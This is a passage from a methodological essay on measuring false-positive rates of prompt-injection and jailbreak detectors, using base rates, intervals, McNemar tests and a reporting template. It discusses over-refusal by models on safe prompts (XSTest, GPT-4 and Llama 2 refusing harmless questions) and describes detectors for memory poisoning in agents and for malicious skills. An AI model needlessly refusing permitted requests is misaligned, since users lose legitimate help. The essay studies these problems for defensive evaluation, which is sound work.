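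In the team's test, by contrast, 45 of the 47 flags were correct, because more than half of the inputs were attacks. The share depends heavily on the base rate:

| Attacks among all requests | FPR 1.1% | FPR 4% | FPR 13.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 68% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 16% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

The filter can still be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. At an FPR of 4%, a flagged request in the million is about 18 times as likely to be an attack as a randomly chosen one (1.8% compared with 0.1%). That may justify a lightweight second check, but blocking every flagged request would turn away more than fifty harmless requests for each attack stopped.

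With its current TPR, the filter would need an FPR of 0.075% for half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of one in a thousand. A team would need about 4,000 benign items with no flags to show that the FPR is below that level.

Shire and Kim did the same kind of calculation for DeBERTa, using its low FPR on ordinary prompts. They found that 89% of flags would be correct if one input in ten were an attack, 43% at one in a hundred, and 7% at one in a thousand. If security-related prompts made up a tenth of benign traffic, the 7% would fall to about 2%.

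Base rates can differ widely even between similar settings. Bhardwaj cites two surveys of marketplaces for agent skills. One found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, during a coordinated attack on a single marketplace. The other covered several platforms and confirmed 157 among 98,380, or 0.16%. SkillFortify's published scores imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills in its own test. With that TPR and an FPR at the upper bound of 1.1%, about 92% of its flags would be correct in the first setting and 12% in the second, where it would raise roughly 1,080 false alarms and find 145 malicious skills.

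### Rates measured on live traffic

A developer with a running product can measure the false-positive rate on the product's own traffic instead of weighting test sets. Anthropic has published such figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with its Claude models for dangerous information about weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from free and paying users. They compared how often the model refused with and without the classifiers, which in this test covered chemical weapons. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, equivalent to 19 conversations. If the classifiers only add refusals, the Wilson interval for the increase is 0.24 to 0.59 points.

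Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a harder test of needless refusals. They allowed FPR to rise by up to 0.5 points on WildChat's longer conversations and up to 5 points on OR-Bench. The increase on live traffic was less than a tenth of the increase they allowed on OR-Bench. They also note that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the overall figure again combines different kinds of requests.

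Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on the successor, which covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. They tested it in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it, on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper doesn't state how many queries there were, so readers can't calculate an interval. (One figure caption instead describes the live rates as coming from the first week after deployment.)

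The successor works in two stages. A lightweight first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, which contributed to the final decision. Fewer than one in a hundred of those queries were ultimately flagged. A first-stage rate of 5.5% would be intolerable if every query sent on were refused, but here the second check only takes some extra computing time.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how well a public collection can stand in for live traffic. They set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both figures are within a factor of three of the target, far closer than any hard-benign set is likely to come. But the live rates differed by nearly a factor of two, so no single correction would convert a WildChat rate into a live one.

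The live figures are refusal or flag rates, which include correct refusals:

$$\text{flag rate} = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\,\text{TPR}$$

When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is practically an upper limit on the FPR. A flag rate of 0.05% means the FPR was at most about 0.05% during that month, whatever share of the flagged queries were harmful. This is enough to show that the system seldom disturbs ordinary users. To find out what share of the flags were correct, someone would have to read a sample of them.

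The two published rates also use different units. The 0.38 points are an increase per conversation, and the 0.05% is a rate per query. At that rate, a conversation of eight queries could have up to a 0.4% chance of at least one flag, so the improvement may be smaller than the two numbers suggest.

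## Deciding whether a result is a stress signal or a deployment estimate

When most teams first test a detector, they have only a small benign set and no live traffic to measure. They can use such a set to show that a claimed false-positive rate is wrong, but not to establish that the rate is low.

### What a small set can refute

Suppose a vendor claims that its filter flags at most 1% of harmless questions about computer security. A customer writes 20 unrelated questions of this kind, and the filter flags two. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of two or more flags would be

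$$1 - 0.99^{20} - 20 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 1.7\%$$

A lower true rate would make the result even less likely, so the customer can reject the claim at the usual 5% level. No result on the same 20 questions could have confirmed the claim, because even with zero flags the upper bound would be 13.9%. A filter with a true rate of 5% would produce zero flags 36% of the time.

The number of flags needed to reject a 1% rate grows slowly with the size of the set:

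| Benign items | Flags that reject a 1% rate | Chance of that many at a true 1% | Upper bound with no flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 6 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

The filter in the running example flagged 2 of 50 prompts, one short of the number that would reject a 1% rate.

A small set reliably reveals only large violations of the claim. On 20 benign questions, a filter with a true false-positive rate of 20% flags at least two of them 93% of the time, but one with a true rate of 5% does so only 26% of the time. So if the customer fails to refute the claim, that supports it only very weakly.

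The customer should also read the two flagged questions before complaining. If one is really an attack, the result is 1 false positive in 19 benign questions, and a filter with a true false-positive rate of 1% would flag at least one of 19 about 17% of the time. If the two are wordings of the same question, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The result also refutes only a claim about security questions. A promise of 1% across all traffic could still be true if security questions were a small part of that traffic.

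A single result can refute some claims without any statistics. If a developer says that a detector never flags routine account messages, one confirmed flag is enough, such as PIGuard's maximum score for the message about an updated password.

### Finding a kind of failure

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to find a specific kind of weakness. Each of its ten types covers one way in which a safe question can resemble an unsafe one, such as a word with two meanings or a violent act in a video game. The 200 unsafe prompts are minimal edits of the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that treats both alike is probably reacting to the word "kill" rather than the meaning.

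Twenty-five questions of one type can be enough for this purpose. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that had a safe context, such as a game or a film, and partially refused the other. The exact interval for the full-refusal rate is 80% to 99.9%, so there is little doubt that the model would fully refuse most questions like these. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 15 of the 25, so the prompt was part of the cause, which a developer can act on.

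A good result means much less than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues write that XSTest has "negative predictive power", meaning that failing on a type of question shows a specific weakness, but doing well does not necessarily show a strength that generalises. GPT-4 fully refused none of the 25 questions with double meanings, but the upper bound on its full-refusal rate is 11.3% even for questions of that kind. All the questions are short, simple and in English, and the tests do not include longer conversations.

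They also found that tiny changes to a prompt could turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse, so they consider the suite mainly useful for identifying systematic failures, not for its results on single examples. When a tester picks out the worst of ten types, chance is likely to have inflated its rate. If a detector's true rate were 1% everywhere, and each type had 20 items, at least one type would show two or more flags 16% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for GPT-4's 13 refusals in 25 questions about fictional characters. If the true rate for this type had been 6.4%, the rate for the whole suite, the probability of 13 or more refusals would be less than one in a billion.

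Yet few users probably encountered refusals like those 13. Röttger and colleagues point out that questions about a fictional character's private details are contrived, whereas people often use words with double meanings. They still count the refusals as evidence that the model overreacts to certain words. A result can be strong evidence of how a model goes wrong even if it is weak evidence of how often users will notice.

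### Comparing two detectors on the same items

A small benign set can also show that one detector produces fewer false positives than another if both run on the same items. Bowyer and colleagues note that much of the effect of item difficulty then cancels out.

The exact McNemar test looks only at the items on which the detectors disagree. Let b be the number that only detector A flags and c the number that only detector B flags. If the two have the same true FPR, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

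$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

(If the formula gives more than 1, the p-value is 1.)

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with two methods and 20 problems. Both solve 7 and both fail on 4. Of the remaining 9, the new method alone solves 8 and the old method alone solves 1. The test ignores the 11 problems where the methods have the same outcome, but the p-value is still 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 3.9%, so the new method is probably better.

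With five disagreements, all in the same direction, the exact test gives a p-value of 6.3%. With six, it gives 3.1%. The detectors must therefore disagree on at least six items for a difference to be significant at the 5% level. In the running example, the team's old filter flagged only 2 of the 50 prompts, so even if a new version flags none of them, there are just two disagreements and the p-value is 50%. The new version may well be better, but the team can't show that with these 50 prompts.

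Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of items needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level. For two detectors whose false-positive rates differ by δ and which disagree on a share d of the items, it comes to

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose the new version halves the FPR from 4% to 2%. If it adds no new false positives, the two versions disagree on 2% of prompts (d = 2%), and the team needs about 385 prompts. If the two versions' errors are unrelated, d is 5.8% and the team needs about 1,140.

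Statisticians disagree about the exact test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider it too conservative and recommend a mid-p version, similar to the mid-P interval. *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, also says that many prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. With five disagreements, all in the same direction, mid-p gives 3.1% instead of 6.3%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation otherwise. The choice matters only in close cases, such as one that Kotawala found on a public leaderboard, where two language models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The p-value was 4.9% with the approximation and 5.4% with the exact test, and a decision should not depend on which side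 of 5% such a result falls.

Two recent papers show that the size of the benign set is a poor guide to whether a difference is real. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) compared a new filter with an older classifier based on word frequencies. The benign items were 238 legitimate Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. The older classifier flagged 14 of them and the new filter flagged 1.

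Chen compared the two false-positive rates with Fisher's exact test, which treats them as if they came from separate sets of questions, and used McNemar's test only for overall accuracy. The published totals don't show whether COGNIT-Guard's one false positive was among the other classifier's 14, but the exact McNemar p-value is small either way. It is 0.02% if the false positive was shared, which makes the disagreements split 13 to 0, and 0.1% if it wasn't, which makes them split 14 to 1. COGNIT-Guard clearly has the lower FPR on questions like these.

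The model's actual false-positive rate is much less certain. Chen gives a Wilson interval of 0.07% to 2.34% for the 1 flag in 238, and the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 2.0%, so the test doesn't show that the rate is below 1%. The rate also applies only to these questions. On a broader Chinese safety benchmark, the same model flagged 380 of 1,406 safe questions, or 27%.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, adapted three existing detectors to check prompts while the prompts remain encrypted, and ran them on 1,805 benign prompts. JBShield flagged 1, GradSafe flagged 3 and Llama Guard flagged 33. The set is more than seven times as large as Chen's, but it can't rank JBShield and GradSafe because their results differ on at most four prompts. The p-value for the difference is 50% if JBShield's one false positive was also among GradSafe's three, and 63% if it wasn't. The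 set does show that both have low false-positive rates on this kind of prompt, with upper bounds of 0.26% for JBShield and 0.43% for GradSafe.

The difference between JBShield and Llama Guard, however, is far too large to be chance. This doesn't make JBShield the better detector. It let through 77% of attacks on average, compared with 39% for Llama Guard, and attacks succeeded as often with JBShield as with no detector. Min and colleagues attribute the low false-positive rates of JBShield and GradSafe to more permissive detection rules.

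Finding no clear difference between detectors is not evidence that they are equal. Kotawala makes this point about MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small for a benchmark of that size to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after accounting for the grouping of questions by subject. With a few hundred benign prompts and a handful of flags, most comparisons between good detectors will be inconclusive.

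### The best of several versions

McNemar's test assumes that developers chose the two detectors before seeing the results, but they often try many versions on the same benign set and report the best one.

Suppose a team tries ten versions of its filter, each with a true FPR of 4%. If their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one version will flag none of the 50 prompts. The lowest observed rate will average about 0.5%, one eighth of the true rate. Real versions of a filter share many errors, which makes this underestimate smaller, but it disappears only if they all make the same errors.

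Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, for language models. They searched for better prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. When they scored every candidate prompt on one set of questions and reported the highest score, it was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and search method. In 67 of 176 cases, the highest score led to the wrong conclusion about whether the search had beaten the default prompt (counting ties as wrong). Part of the gap is not due to luck, because their reference values use their own reporting method, which averages over candidates instead of picking one. But in separate simulations, the bias grew with the number of candidates.

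A bias of one or three percentage points would be large for a detector with an FPR near 1%, because even one point would be as large as the rate itself.

As with thresholds, the simplest remedy is to choose on one set and measure on another. Xu and colleagues did this with 80 agent tasks. On the first 40, the best way of organising the agent beat the standard one by 3.75 points, or 3 runs in 80. On the other 40, the advantage was zero. They recorded the claim as "not confirmed", which they distinguish from showing that the two are equivalent. They did not search the second set for another winner.

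If the team has no fresh prompts, it can at least use a more conservative upper bound. To be 95% confident about all ten versions at once, it can calculate a 99.5% bound for each. For zero flags in 50, this raises the upper bound from 5.8% to 10.1%, and the bound remains valid whichever version the team picks.

Readers should also look for other measurements of the same filter. Chen's abstract reports an FPR of 0.00% for a form of COGNIT-Guard that sends only uncertain questions to the larger model. That figure comes from a live test with 48 benign questions, so its upper bound is 6.1%. The abstract omits the result of an offline run on all 238 benign questions, which used the same threshold but precomputed features and had an FPR of 2.52% (6 flags). A filter with that rate would flag none of 48 questions in 29% of tests, so the two results are compatible.

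### Conditions for a deployment estimate

A release decision depends on the share of the product's own harmless requests that the filter will flag. A test result is a usable estimate of that share only if it meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | What the result is if the condition fails |
|---|---|
| The items are a random sample of the traffic the filter will screen | A stress signal |
| The team fixed the threshold before seeing these items' scores | An imprecise estimate, often too low |
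| The items are independent, or the analysis allows for groups | An imprecise estimate with too narrow an interval |
| Someone has checked the labels, at least of the flagged items | An imprecise estimate, usually too high |
| The upper bound is below the highest rate the product can tolerate | An imprecise estimate, even if everything else is sound |

The source of the items comes first because more data can't repair it. (A set that is easier than real traffic is not even a stress signal. A clean result on such a set mostly shows that the detector isn't badly broken.)

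*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant false material in an AI agent's stored memory. The original false-positive rate came from sessions in which an attacker had planted material but the agent leaked nothing. A preregistered follow-up then tested 13 models on sessions that contained only ordinary facts, such as meeting times and contact details. The detector flagged these harmless sessions exactly when the agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message, which some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, routinely do. The false-positive rate therefore depended mainly on which model the customer used, and the first test had not measured this effect.

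Fixing the threshold in advance has no downside, but ranking detectors often doesn't require it. Liu set thresholds on the evaluation data, which is acceptable for comparing detectors but not for predicting a false-positive rate in deployment. Shire and Kim fixed every threshold before running their hard-benign set and audited its labels, so the source of the prompts is the only reason their results are stress signals rather than deployment estimates.

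The last condition depends on the highest false-positive rate the product can tolerate, which a test can't determine. If a product receives 20,000 harmless requests a day and its staff can review 200 false alarms a day, the highest tolerable rate is 1%. The team should set this limit before the test, because they may be tempted to accept 5% after seeing an upper bound of 4.8%.

The same data can lead to different decisions, depending on how large an increase in refusals a product can tolerate. When Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers on live conversations, the interval for that increase was 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points. That is good enough for a product that can tolerate 1 point and too high for one that can tolerate only 0.2. For a limit of 0.5 points, the result doesn't justify either approving or rejecting the filter, and the team would need to test more conversations.

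By these standards, the 4% in the running example is a stress signal, since the team wrote the 50 prompts to resemble attacks. It would not be enough for most release decisions even if the prompts had been a random sample of traffic, because an upper bound of 12.1% is too high for most products.

### Two objections

A developer might reply that some number is better than none, because the team has to decide whether to release the filter and 2 of 50 is all the evidence it has.

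The result is useful to a team that feared a true rate of 20% or 30% on attack-like prompts, because it makes such a rate very unlikely. But as an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, a number from the wrong population can be worse than no number. DeBERTa flagged 38% of the hard-benign prompts in PIDS-Bench and 1.2% of the ordinary ones. A team that planned around the 38% might reject a detector that would have served its users well, while a team with no number would at least know that it had to measure the rate.

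Better evidence also often takes little work to collect. The team can run the filter on 1,000 random requests from its logs without acting on the results. The requests don't need labels first, because the flag rate is an upper limit on the FPR. If the filter flags 4 of the 1,000, the upper bound on the FPR is 0.9%, and someone can read the four in a few minutes. A team whose product has no users yet can use WildChat instead.

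The other objection is that wording these distinctions carefully is wasted effort, because readers remember the percentage and forget the caveats.

People often forget that XSTest is a diagnostic suite. Chen's comparison with other systems has a column headed "XSTest FPR", which doesn't tell readers what kind of test it is. The column gives GPT-4 a rate of 18.4%, or 46 of 250, whereas Röttger and colleagues had counted 16 full refusals and 5 partial ones for GPT-4. The difference could come from the version of GPT-4 or from the definition of a refusal, and readers can't tell which from the heading.

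This is a good reason to move the caveats out of a separate limitations section, but not to omit them. The team can put them in the result itself, where they are hard to remove. "Flagged 2 of 50 attack-like prompts" is only a little longer than "FPR 4%", and anyone who copies it also copies the sample size and the kind of prompt. For very small sets, the team can omit the percentage, though some readers will still calculate it and drop the rest.

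### A reporting template

Six entries are enough for most results. The middle column describes the running example, assuming that the team wrote each prompt separately. The right-hand column describes an invented follow-up that would support a claim about deployment for a product that can tolerate a 1% FPR.

| Entry | Original test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 2 of 50 benign prompts and 45 of 60 attacks flagged | 1 of 600 benign requests flagged |
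| Interval and method | FPR 0.5% to 13.7%, TPR 62% to 85% (two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson) | FPR at most 0.8% (one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson) |
| Source of items | Prompts that the team wrote to resemble attacks; two people checked the labels | Random sample of one month's requests; two people checked the labels |
| Threshold | 0.80, fixed before the test | 0.80, unchanged |
| Grouping | 50 separate prompts with no shared templates | No two requests from the same conversation |
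| Permitted claim | The filter wrongly flags some attack-like prompts | The filter flagged fewer than 1% of harmless requests in that month's traffic |

If the 50 prompts had instead come from ten templates, the grouping entry would be "ten templates with five wordings each", and the team would have to replace the interval with one that accounts for the grouping. If the team had tried several versions of the filter on these prompts, it should report the number of versions beside the threshold.

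Suppose the team's original summary was "FPR 4%, suitable for deployment". The first half omits the number and source of the prompts, and the second half doesn't follow from it. Whether a filter is suitable also depends on how many attacks it catches and what happens to a flagged request. A better version would be:

> At a threshold of 0.80, fixed before the test, the filter flagged 2 of 50 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks (95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.5% to 13.7%) and 45 of 60 attacks (62% to 85%). The team has not yet measured how often the filter flags ordinary users' requests, and will run it on a random sample of those requests before deciding whether to let it block anything.
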